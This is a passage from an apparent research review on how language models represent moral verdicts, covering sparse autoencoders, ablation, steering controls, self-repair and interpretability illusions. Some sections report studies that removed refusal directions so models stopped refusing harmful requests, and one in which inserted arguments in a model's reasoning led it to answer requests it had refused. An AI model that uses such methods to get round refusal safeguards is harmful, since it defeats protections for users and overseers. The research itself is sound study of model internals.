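A value of 1 means the SAE captures the whole difference between the two versions, and 0 means it does no better than treating them as identical. With "morally" in the prompt, the average was below zero in 13 of the 14 SAEs. Without that word, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. The SAEs approximate each hidden state fairly well, but changing "comforting" to "mocking" changes the hidden state by less than the approximation error. A failure to find moral features is therefore weak evidence that a model has no moral representation.

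The approximation error can also make an ablation look effective. In an early test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researchers removed 97 supposedly moral features and replaced the hidden state with the sum of the remaining features. The moral score fell by 0.099, but removing 97 random features in the same way lowered it by 0.092, so nearly all of the effect came from the replacement. Later experiments kept the approximation error in the hidden state.

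### What survived the stricter tests

Some features did respond to moral content. Liga and colleagues also selected features by comparing moral pairs with other normative pairs that had the same ending. In 11 SAEs, these features were only 9 to 40% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. Yet removing them had almost no measurable effect on verdicts, except in one SAE.

The researchers then searched again on half of the 227 pairs and tested the features they found on the other half. In four of the ten SAEs they tested, removing the features lowered the moral preference by 5 to 10% and the other normative preference by little or nothing, but only when the prompt did not contain "morally". The effect was about half as large as on the pairs used to select the features. Many of the features respond to words such as "stealing", "torture" and "fraud", so part of the remaining effect could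 be a reaction to unpleasant words.

But unpleasant words cannot explain every such effect. In 73 further pairs, the two versions differ only in emotionally neutral words, such as "with" and "without". In Llama-3.2-1B, removing neurons chosen for a moral difference still lowered the moral preference by 6%, while the other normative preference rose by 1%. Only one other model of the 14 showed the same pattern.

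The word "morally" also affects which features the search finds. Features that separate moral from other normative pairs outnumbered features that separate kinds of norm in 12 of the 14 SAEs when the prompt contained the word, but in only three when it did not. The word might bring out a representation of morality that the model otherwise uses little. It might also fit the moral pairs better, since "comforting a child is morally right" is a more natural sentence than "trimming the hedges is morally right". The results with "socially" at least partly support the second explanation. Pairs about manners stood apart from the other non-moral norms in five SAEs when the prompt ended in "socially", but in none when it ended in "morally".

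### Random directions and the strength of a push

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will change what it writes, so a steering result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Liga and colleagues built a moral direction in Llama-3.2-1B and steered the model along it from α = −3 to α = 3. This moved the verdict score over a range of 0.48, while twenty random directions moved it by 0.12 on average, about a quarter as much.

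But the random directions varied widely. One of them moved the score by 0.35, and three of the 20 had at least half the effect of the moral direction. A study with only one random control could have found a huge advantage or a slight one, depending on which direction it drew. The moral direction beat all 20 controls, but an ordinary direction would do the same by chance one time in 21.

In Reblitz-Richardson's study, such a comparison changed the result. To test whether the harm direction affects judgments, the study first added it to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which flipped 23% of replies to the opposite judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the test with vectors of equal length along the harm direction and a random direction. This time the harm direction flipped no replies and moved them towards "safe", whereas making a request seem more harmful should move them away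 from it. The causal claim now rests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in which steering flipped 33% of replies.

The wrong strength can also hide an effect. In an earlier attempt, steering with the unscaled difference in means had no effect, and Reblitz-Richardson traced this failure to the size of the vector.

Testing several doses guards against both errors. Liga and colleagues added their direction for good and bad at 0.5, 1 and 2 times its length, then subtracted the same amounts. They counted the direction as effective only if adding and subtracting it moved the score opposite ways, each by at least a tenth of the normal gap between the two versions. General damage is unlikely to pass this test because it tends to weaken verdicts whether the direction is added or subtracted, but a direction for emotional tone could still pass.

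Comparisons with random directions also depend on how those directions are drawn. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate of the hidden state accounts for 59% of the variance, and a direction drawn uniformly at random will usually give it little weight. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used random directions that follow the same pattern of variation as the hidden states. In OLMo-3, two uniformly drawn directions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.012, whereas 5% of the matched directions exceed 0.070. A similarity of 0.05 is therefore about four times the typical value for uniformly drawn directions but unremarkable for matched ones.

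Reblitz-Richardson inserted increasingly forceful arguments into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, claiming that a harmful request was harmless. As the arguments grew stronger, the hidden state moved steadily towards compliance along the refusal direction. But about one in five of 500 matched random directions showed a movement at least as large, so the shift was not specific to refusal. The evidence that the arguments worked is that the model answered six of ten requests it had previously refused.

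Random directions are still an easy baseline to beat because they represent nothing in particular. Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama's refusals use broad moral content, but the refusals might respond only to several aspects of harm. Four harm directions captured 21% of the moral content that drove refusal, while four directions built from positive and negative sentiment captured 24% and random directions captured less than 0.2%. The harm result therefore does not show a link specific to harm. A claim that a direction is moral needs the same kind of comparison, with directions for emotional tone, danger or other norms.

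### Descriptions of neurons and their effects

Researchers can also label components as moral without intervening on them. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* used Transluce, a platform that collects the texts that most activate each neuron, uses a language model to propose descriptions of the neuron, and keeps the description that best predicts its activity. The study ran the model on 54 moral prompts and counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description matched a fixed rule.

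About 5% of the neurons that the platform listed had ethical descriptions. On trolley problems, the most active of these typically ranked third in the list, compared with ninth on other moral prompts. The researchers argue that the 5% does not show that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers, because neurons without ethical descriptions might contribute much to its moral judgments. They also reject the third-place rank as evidence that ethics plays a large part, because a very active neuron may have no influence on the verdict. They did not check the descriptions against the neurons' behaviour on these prompts.

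The SAE results show how such a label could be wrong. Most ordinary passages containing the word "morally" are about ethics, so an automatic description of a feature that responds to this word would probably mention ethics. Yet the feature responds almost as strongly when "is morally" appears in a sentence about a harvest.

Causal tests have the opposite weakness, because they show that a verdict depends on a component but not what the component represents. In the first search by Liga and colleagues, the first layer's block of neurons had the largest effect of any component on moral verdicts in Llama-3.2-1B (0.316). Its effect was almost as large on other normative pairs (0.300) and still considerable on neutral ones (0.202), because the block carries information about which word differs between the two versions in a pair.

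In the trolley problems, some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to the switching mechanism, such as a lever. The study suggests that incidental wording might change a verdict through neurons associated with the subject matter. Researchers could combine the two methods to test this. They could reword the story without changing who lives or dies, then ablate those neurons and check whether the verdict still changes with the wording.

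### An experiment that could decide the point

The experiments on moral foundations by Yu and colleagues and by Reblitz-Richardson lacked several of these controls. To test whether a care direction, for example, is specifically moral, researchers could start with matched pairs like the seatbelt cases, where the person at risk is either one's child or oneself. They would score every pair using the same answer words, with "morally", without it, and with a word for another kind of norm, such as "socially".

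Researchers would build the care direction on half of the pairs and test it on the rest. They would build a direction for prudence the same way, including any search for the best layer. They would then need to add and subtract each direction at several strengths, and compare its effects with those of directions for emotional tone and at least 99 random directions matched to the model's hidden states. With 99 random directions, a direction no different from them would have the largest effect only one time in 100.

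The care direction would count as moral if it changed the verdict about the child more than the verdict about oneself, and if this difference were larger than the prudence direction's difference in favor of the verdict about oneself. The care direction's difference would also have to appear without "morally" in the prompt and exceed the effect of emotional tone at the same strength. If the care direction changed both verdicts equally, it would be part of a more general system of evaluation. If the difference appeared only when the prompt contained "morally", its effect would depend on that word.

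## What follows when ablation impairs one task and spares another

If removing a direction weakened a model's verdict about endangering a child but left its verdict about endangering oneself unchanged, the result would be a single dissociation. Experiments on language models have already found several. The rules neuropsychologists developed for interpreting dissociations in patients help to judge how strong the evidence from each one is.

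### Ablations set against tasks

In the table below, "description" covers judgments that aren't about anyone's conduct, such as how good a harvest was or how large an animal is. "Impaired" in the last column means the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

| Ablated part | Moral verdicts | Other norms | Description | Grammar or price | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attention heads, 14 models (Liga and colleagues) | impaired | impaired | impaired | untested | untested |
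| Neurons chosen for a moral difference, four Llama models (Liga and colleagues) | slightly impaired | spared | spared | untested | untested |
| Direction for moral words, seven of eight models (Liga and colleagues) | slightly impaired | spared or less impaired | spared | untested | untested |
| Morality direction, reversed, Qwen2.5-7B (Cho and colleagues) | impaired | untested | spared | improved | untested |
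| Refusal direction, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B (Reblitz-Richardson) | spared | untested | untested | untested | impaired |
| Refusal direction, Llama-3.1-8B (Reblitz-Richardson) | impaired | untested | untested | untested | impaired |
| Judgment direction, OLMo-3 (Reblitz-Richardson) | spared | untested | untested | untested | more refusals |

Nearly half of the cells are empty. For example, none of these studies removed the ten heads and then asked the model for help with a crime, and none removed the refusal direction and then asked about table manners.

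The filled cells also use different measures. Liga and colleagues record how strongly a model prefers the better of two phrases, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.31 counts as impairment even though the model still favors the same phrase. Reblitz-Richardson counts right answers, so the task would count as spared after the same drop. A task marked "spared" in one row may therefore have changed as much as a task marked "impaired" in another.

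To separate moral verdicts from verdicts based on other norms, researchers would need an ablation that impairs judgments of prudence or manners and spares moral ones. No row of the table has that pattern. The neurons in the four Llama models provide only weak evidence of the reverse pattern, which is also needed, because removing them affected judgments about the child's seatbelt and one's own about equally.

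Moral and grammatical judgment come closer to a double dissociation. Cho and colleagues also reversed a grammar direction, which lowered the agreement between the model's grammar ratings and people's. The dissociation would be complete if moral ratings held steady under that reversal, but Cho and colleagues discuss only its effect on grammar. A double dissociation would be evidence against a single scale for everything good and bad. It would not show whether one system judges theft, rudeness and recklessness, because grammar is not a standard for conduct.

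### Harm, refusal and moral verdicts

The evidence on refusal still lacks the converse result, an ablation that makes moral verdicts worse without changing refusals. Removing the judgment direction from OLMo-3 was the obvious way to look for one, but moral accuracy did not fall and refusals became more common.

When Reblitz-Richardson removed only half of Llama's refusal direction, moral accuracy dropped while the refusal rate stayed at 90%. In OLMo-3, removing the full direction eliminated refusal but left moral accuracy intact. Together, the two results look like a double dissociation.

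There are two reasons to doubt it. First, the results come from different models, and Caramazza's assumption that all the subjects are organised alike is implausible here, since Llama's refusals seem to draw on moral content that OLMo-3's do not. Second, a refusal rate can hide damage. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds 1. If half-removal halves that signal from 3 to 1.5, the model still refuses as often as before.

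The results of Zhao and colleagues on harmfulness have a different shape. They steered rather than ablated, and the harmfulness direction affected both answers about harm and refusals, while the refusal direction mainly affected refusals. A chain of two stages would produce this pattern:

request → estimate of harm → refusal

If a model estimates harm first and then uses that estimate to decide whether to refuse, disturbing the estimate affects everything after it, including refusal, while disturbing the refusal stage affects only refusal. No intervention on either stage could then change the estimate and leave refusal untouched, unless some other route to refusal took over. The lack of a double dissociation would therefore not be evidence that the two stages are the same.

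When Zhao and colleagues deleted the formatting tokens that follow the user's request, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests. The deletion works like an ablation that impairs refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal exactly the same. Zhao and colleagues read that signal from the hidden state at the end of the request, which deleting later tokens cannot alter because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, which would be odd if the two were the same direction.

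The evidence therefore supports treating harm recognition and refusal as separable stages, but it consists of a single dissociation and a one-way effect, not a double dissociation. For moral verdicts in general, two models show a single dissociation and a third provides a counterexample.

### Self-repair

A model can still perform a task after a component it normally uses for that task is ablated. The simplest reason is that a second component carries the same information. Another is that later components partly make up for the loss.

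McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time from a language model and found that another layer often compensated. They also found late layers that lower the probability of whichever word the model currently rates most likely. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and teaches some networks to tolerate damage.

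Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing after the loss of a single attention head. A head contributes to the score of the correct next word directly, through the vector it adds, and indirectly, through later components that respond to that vector. Rushing and Nanda define

self-repair = (change in the word's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

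If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. They measured self-repair over a million tokens of ordinary text in several models. Many heads in later layers showed it, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

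Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the fact asserted, and asked for a verdict of "True" or "False". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers then varied the core's signal by degrees. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. Most of the later components they examined followed a straight line:

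contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Of the 81 components that the core could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights because they counteract the core even in an undamaged model.

A counterweight can produce apparent repair. Suppose, for example, that the core contributes 6λ to the verdict and a counterweight contributes 1 − 3λ.

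| Core signal | Core | Counterweight | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (λ = 1) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Removed (λ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The core contributed 6, but removing it lowered the total by only 3 because the counterweight stopped opposing it. No backup switched on in response to the damage. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half-doses between them fairly well, whereas a backup that activated only after a failure would produce a flat stretch and then a jump.

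Ahmad and colleagues tested a single task, reading the answer from one word, and moral verdicts may behave differently. If moral verdicts behave the same way, the losses that Liga and colleagues measured after removing ten heads understate what those heads contribute. OLMo-3 may also have kept its moral accuracy because other components made up for the missing judgment direction. Removing that direction together with other candidate parts could help test this. In the models with a core of two neurons, altering both at a low dose moved the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, so testing parts one at a time can miss their joint effects.

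### Damage that the ablation itself creates

The opposite error is to take a failure as proof that the model used the missing part for the task. Zero, for instance, may lie far outside the values that the component normally takes. Ahmad and colleagues' dose makes the problem measurable. If a component has the value a on one version of a pair, m is the midpoint between its values on the two versions, and an ablation sets it to v, then

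λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for "comforting a crying child" and 3 for "mocking a crying child", so the midpoint m is 4. Setting the neuron to 4 removes the difference between the two phrases. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −4 for comforting and +4 for mocking, so both phrases now look like extreme cases of mocking. Mean ablation does better on average, but if the neuron's mean over the whole dataset is 3.5, comforting still receives a dose of −0.5, halfway to a full reversal. The error grows when the two phrases have nearly the same value, because the dose is divided by a − m, which is then small.

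The arithmetic applies to directions too. Cho and colleagues reversed a direction, which reflects values around zero, so 5 and 3 become −5 and −3. Reflecting them around their midpoint, 4, would only have swapped them. If sentences are not centred near zero along the morality direction, reversal shifts every sentence to an unusual position as well as exchanging good and bad. Ratings of animals' size and the weather's wetness hardly changed, which suggests that the shift did not disrupt ratings in general, but ratings of value might be more sensitive to it.

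Removing a component can also make later components perform worse, which Rushing and Nanda call "downstream breakage". If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by 0.9, the extra 0.4 comes from later components that lost an input they relied on. An early component that helps a model identify which word differs between two phrases can therefore look essential to moral judgment.

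Llama's lost moral accuracy may be an example of this. Reblitz-Richardson copied activity from harmless requests into harmful ones at various layers. Up to about the middle of the network, this consistently shifted Llama away from refusal. At layer 16 it no longer did, though it still affected OLMo-3. Refusal seems to be determined at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo-3. On Reblitz-Richardson's account, ablating Llama's refusal direction therefore disrupts moral information that the model is still using for other purposes. If so, the damage to moral judgment would not show that refusing and judging are the same process.

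### When damage improves performance

In Cho and colleagues' study, price ratings became more accurate after the researchers reversed the morality direction. Neurologists know of similar cases, in which brain damage improves some ability. Narinder Kapur drew attention to them in a 1996 article and called the effect paradoxical functional facilitation. He returned to the subject in *Paradoxical functional facilitation and recovery in neurological and psychiatric conditions* (Kapur, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011).

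Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues (2019) revisit the classic animal example, the Sprague effect, in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function*. Cats that had lost a large area on one side of the brain showed a severe, lasting failure to attend to things on the opposite side. In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second lesion reversed the deficit.

Healthy people show a milder version of this effect. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) describes experiments in which briefly disrupting part of the brain with magnetic stimulation improved spatial attention. The explanation is that each hemisphere inhibits the other, so disrupting one frees the other from inhibition. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) used a computer model of hearing and repeating words to reproduce cases where a second lesion reverses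 the effects of the first. In the model, this reversal depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition.

In all these cases, the damaged part had been influencing the ability that improved. The improvement is therefore evidence that the two are connected rather than independent.

The improvement in price ratings rules out some explanations that would remain possible if those ratings had stayed the same. General damage should not make price ratings more accurate, and a shared resource that helps with both tasks can't explain why moral ratings got worse while price ratings got better. But a single process that helped with moral ratings and hindered price ratings would produce this result. Ruling that out requires another intervention that moves both kinds of rating in the same direction, as in Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association.

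Some improvements have a duller cause. Before a model computes its word scores, it divides the final hidden state by a number that grows with the state's length. Ablation usually shortens the state, so the model divides by less and all the remaining scores grow. Rushing and Nanda give the effect for a head with no components after it:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

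S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. If the old score is 15, a helpful head contributed 0.2, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head raises the score by 0.30 − 0.204, or about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda suggest that rescaling may account for as much as 30% of self-repair, while Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their task. Since rescaling affects every score, an improvement on only one task is harder to attribute to rescaling.

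### Lesions in a system that engineers understand

Researchers can test the reasoning behind lesion experiments on a machine whose workings are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with a simulation of the chip in a late-1970s Atari game console. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, to see whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

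Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others, and removing some of these stopped only one game. By the usual reasoning, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need, and the pattern would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

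The example weakens the case for inferring separate modules from lesions more than the paper states. Disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong, and disabling another stops only Space Invaders. This is a perfect double dissociation, with complete failures, no noise and identical chips, yet the chip contains no module for either game. As with Plaut's reading network, it would be a mistake to name the parts after the tasks.

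Jonas and Kording suggest testing operations instead of whole games. If the chip performed the same calculation at every step, a lesion would reveal much more about the damaged part. Like a game, a moral verdict involves several different operations: reading the sentence, identifying who is affected, estimating harm, applying a standard and choosing a word. An ablation could disrupt any of these.

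In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues found similar evidence in artificial networks trained to recognize images. When they deleted units, those that responded selectively to one class of image were no more important for performance than units with no clear preference. A neuron that is active mainly on moral sentences may likewise matter little for moral verdicts.

In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a standard test from brain scanning to find units in 18 language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Removing a small fraction of these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while removing as many random units did not. When the researchers looked for units specialised for social reasoning, the results differed between models. Even the language result is one-sided, because every task reaches these models as text, so damage to language should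 impair moral verdicts too, and that wouldn't show how the model makes them.

### What models allow and brains do not

Koenigs and colleagues had to compare six patients with other people, but researchers can compare a model with itself by testing it before and after removing a part, and can then restore it exactly. They can repeat this with 20 random sets of heads, as Liga and colleagues did, or with several doses. Brains also reorganise over months after an injury, while a model's weights stay fixed during these experiments, so any compensation must come from existing connections.

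Even precise lesions can suggest parts that do not exist, as Jonas and Kording's did despite being cleaner than any in neurology. In language models, the result can depend on which components researchers remove. In the same Llama models, Liga and colleagues found shared machinery when they removed attention heads and a small moral difference when they removed selected neurons. Neurologists face a version of this problem too, since the vmPFC is not a discrete structure, but anatomy limits their choices. Interpretability researchers have more freedom because they can define a new direction with every new set of sentences.

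Generalising is hard in both fields. Even a thousand ablations of OLMo-3 are a case study of one model, and the contrast with Llama shows how much two models can differ. With models, though, researchers can at least repeat the whole experiment on another one within days.

### The deciding result

A useful comparison is between two ablations of the same model, A and B, each tested on moral and prudential versions of the same scenarios. The percentages below are invented and show how much of the model's normal preference remains after each ablation.

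| Ablation | Moral verdicts | Prudential verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A | 50% | 95% |
| B | 95% | 50% |

Both scores fall from the first row to the second, but from A to B one rises while the other falls. This is Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association, which no single process could produce. This conclusion requires the small losses to be larger than the noise. If the scores with small losses were exactly 100% instead, a single process that favors one kind of verdict at the expense of the other could still explain the results, as long as each score levels off at its maximum.

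A and B would need the same controls as a care direction, such as fresh scenarios and several doses, and researchers would have to set each part to the midpoint between its values on the two versions of a scenario pair. The pattern would also have to hold for new subjects, from broken promises to stolen wages, to avoid the mistake Jonas and Kording described. A part that mattered only for seatbelts would be like the transistor that mattered only for Donkey Kong. If A passed, it would be a mechanism that matters specifically for moral verdicts. If researchers found no pair of parts like A and B among heads, neurons and directions, even when they removed them in combination, and every loss on moral verdicts came with a matching loss on prudential ones, the case for a separate moral mechanism in that model would be very weak.

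## Does steering show what the model normally uses to judge?

The two-dimensional example showed that steering can change a verdict through a direction the model did not use to reach it. Changing a verdict by steering along a "care" direction may therefore reveal little about how a model judges cruelty without steering. Even if the model does normally use that direction, steering may have changed its wording but not its judgment.

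### A pathway that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which an intervention works for the wrong reason. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

V = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

so V always equals x. Let x be 1 for comforting a crying child and −1 for mocking one. The verdict depends entirely on unit 3. Unit 1 holds the same information but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could change the output but is always zero.

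The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two units that contribute nothing. Comforting has a value of 0.71 along v and mocking has −0.71, so copying comforting's value into the run on mocking adds (1, 1, 0) to the activations.

| Run | Hidden units | Verdict V |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Mocking | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Mocking, unit 1 copied | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Mocking, unit 2 copied | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
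| Mocking, unit 3 copied | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Mocking, v copied | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Mocking, v removed | (−0.5, 0.5, −1) | 0 |

Copying unit 1 or unit 2 alone doesn't change the verdict, but copying along v turns disapproval into full approval. Unit 1 supplies the difference between the two sentences, and unit 2 allows that difference to affect the verdict. Ablating v brings the verdict on both acts to zero. By the usual tests, v is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the verdict, even though the verdict normally depends on unit 3 alone.

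Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". They trained a direction in one layer of neurons so that copying activity along it would favor "John". Doing so reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. But copying the activity of the whole layer, which includes everything along that direction, made the preference 8% stronger. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the direction's effect fell to 13.5%.

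Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the hidden state that passed the same checks. It changed the preference by 141%, where anything above 100% reverses the preference on average. After they removed the ineffective part of the direction, the effect was still 128%. Copying the whole hidden state changed the preference by 124%. They also found the attention heads that write to this direction. Most of the moral directions in earlier experiments are in the hidden state too, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

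### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the small network, the obviously correct direction is unit 3, or (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the second part alone keeps 20% of the effect, so the verdict on mocking rises from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1.

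By the same calculation, v keeps 40% of its effect, so the test would favor the wrong direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length one, but that doesn't help in this network, because both directions then keep their full effect. The test can distinguish them only in a network with more than one output.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Copying along the trained direction changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, since three components with effects of this size would together change it.

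Neither objection explains why copying the whole layer failed to reproduce the effect. Wu and colleagues would accept a well-supported case of this kind as a discovery about how networks distribute information over many neurons, not as an illusion. That is reasonable if the claim is only that the direction can control the answer. But the whole-layer result is evidence against the stronger claim that the model normally reaches its answer through the direction.

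### A part with a larger effect than the whole

That comparison works more generally. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up:

effect of the whole state ≈ effect of the direction + effect of the rest

If a direction moves the verdict by 3 and the whole state moves it by 1, the rest of the state must move it back by 2. So the direction's larger effect doesn't mean it isolates the concept better.

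In one paper's example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review, and its answer depends on whether "terrible" or "great" is more probable. A direction trained to change the answer shifted it three times as far as copying the entire final state. Across the paper's experiments, most of the excess over copying the whole state disappeared when the direction was trained to match that effect instead of being rewarded for ever larger ones.

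A difference in means is not trained to produce a large effect, so it is less prone to this problem. But the problem can return when researchers choose a layer by the size of its effect, as Yu and colleagues did. Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiments on refusal and judgment already include the comparison with copying everything.

Research on editing facts had produced a similar warning. Researchers would locate the layer that seemed to store a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and then confirm the location by editing that layer and changing the model's answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues pointed out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or even the best place to edit. According to Makelov and colleagues, the study found that edits also work in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

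One explanation comes from Makelov and colleagues, who showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it can activate a normally inactive pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. When they removed the ineffective part of these directions, the edits' success score fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. Likewise, the layer where steering changes moral verdicts may not be the layer where the model forms them.

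### Different directions, the same effect

Even when a steering direction lies on an active pathway, other directions may have the same effect. With the earlier verdict score, V = 2 × (first number) − (second number), adding (1, 0) to a hidden state raises V by 2. Adding (0, −2), which is perpendicular to (1, 0), also raises V by 2. The effects are equal because the two directions differ by (1, 2), and adding (1, 2) to a hidden state leaves V unchanged.

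Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for real models. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in the hidden state into a change in the output, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv whenever Jv₀ = 0

so any such v₀ can be added to a steering vector without changing its effect, as long as the push is small. A moral verdict score is a single number, which makes the problem worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, a small push in at least 2,047 independent directions would leave the score for any one sentence unchanged.

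Their experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. For each of five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, they built one vector from the difference in means and another from the direction along which the hidden states varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either vector produced texts that scored within 0.27 standard deviations of each other. The scores would also be this close if neither vector had much effect. The negative similarities also mean little, because the sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary.

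In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector and again found little difference. These added vectors had a length of only one, which may be too small to make a difference even if the later layers respond to them.

Still, the algebra alone shows that we can't conclude a direction is the model's representation of right and wrong just because it changes the verdict. Testing many sentences and several kinds of answer reduces the number of candidate directions, because two directions with the same effect on one score may have different effects on another. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions, which suggests that more than one candidate may remain.

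### Outside the normal range

Steering can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They tested three common kinds of intervention, including one based on differences in means, and all three produced states that were further from the natural states than natural states are from each other.

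An unnatural state can be harmless. Even copying the correct unit in Makelov and colleagues' network gives (−1, 0, 1), a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues call a shift into such a state harmless if it lies along directions that do not affect later computation. They call it pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, which may produce the answer the researcher expected, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Which of these effects matters depends on the claim being tested.

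*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* shows how to check whether steering pushes a model outside its normal range. In this 2026 study, the researchers steered Gemma 3 and compared the resulting hidden states with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The steered states had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the original ones. The middle 90% of natural similarities ran from 0.997 to 1.000, so "above 0.99" doesn't guarantee that every steered state was within that range. A control provides stronger evidence. Steering at the next token moved the hidden state about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so distance from the normal range cannot explain the result.

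Some of the pushes in moral experiments are larger. Yu and colleagues added vectors up to a fifth as long as a typical hidden state. Adding a vector of that length perpendicular to the state lowers the cosine similarity with the original to 0.98. Liga and colleagues' largest push in Llama-3.2-1B was about half as long as the state, which would lower the similarity to 0.89 if the push were perpendicular. These figures alone don't show that the pushes went too far, because natural variation differs between models and layers, but the pushes are large enough that researchers should check.

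Even a moderate push can move a model away from its natural states if those states lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a model whose predictions followed a bell-shaped distribution centred on 300 or 700. Steering in a straight line from the state for 300 towards the state for 700 moved the centre to 500 but spread the predictions too widely. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that first maps the curve and then moves the state along it. If states for "clearly wrong", "debatable" and "clearly right" also form a curve, a straight push from wrong towards right could pass through states that represent no natural verdict.

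A steering vector may also work on some prompts and fail or backfire on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this mainly to differences that point in different directions across the pairs used to build the vector. For example, if two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either. The study found that when the differences were more closely aligned on average, the vectors had larger effects and backfired on fewer prompts. A general "morality" direction built from pairs about cruelty, cheating and desecration together could easily have this weakness. Reporting how closely the differences align within each set of pairs would help readers judge how well one direction represents them.

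### When the answer moves but the judgment may not

Electrical stimulation of the brain illustrates the other doubt about steering. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied weak currents to the exposed brains of awake patients. When a current made a patient's hand move, the patient typically said that Penfield had moved it. The stimulated area takes part in ordinary movement, but the current had bypassed the decision to move. Similarly, steering a late layer of a language model could make it output "acceptable" without affecting the steps the model normally uses to evaluate an act.

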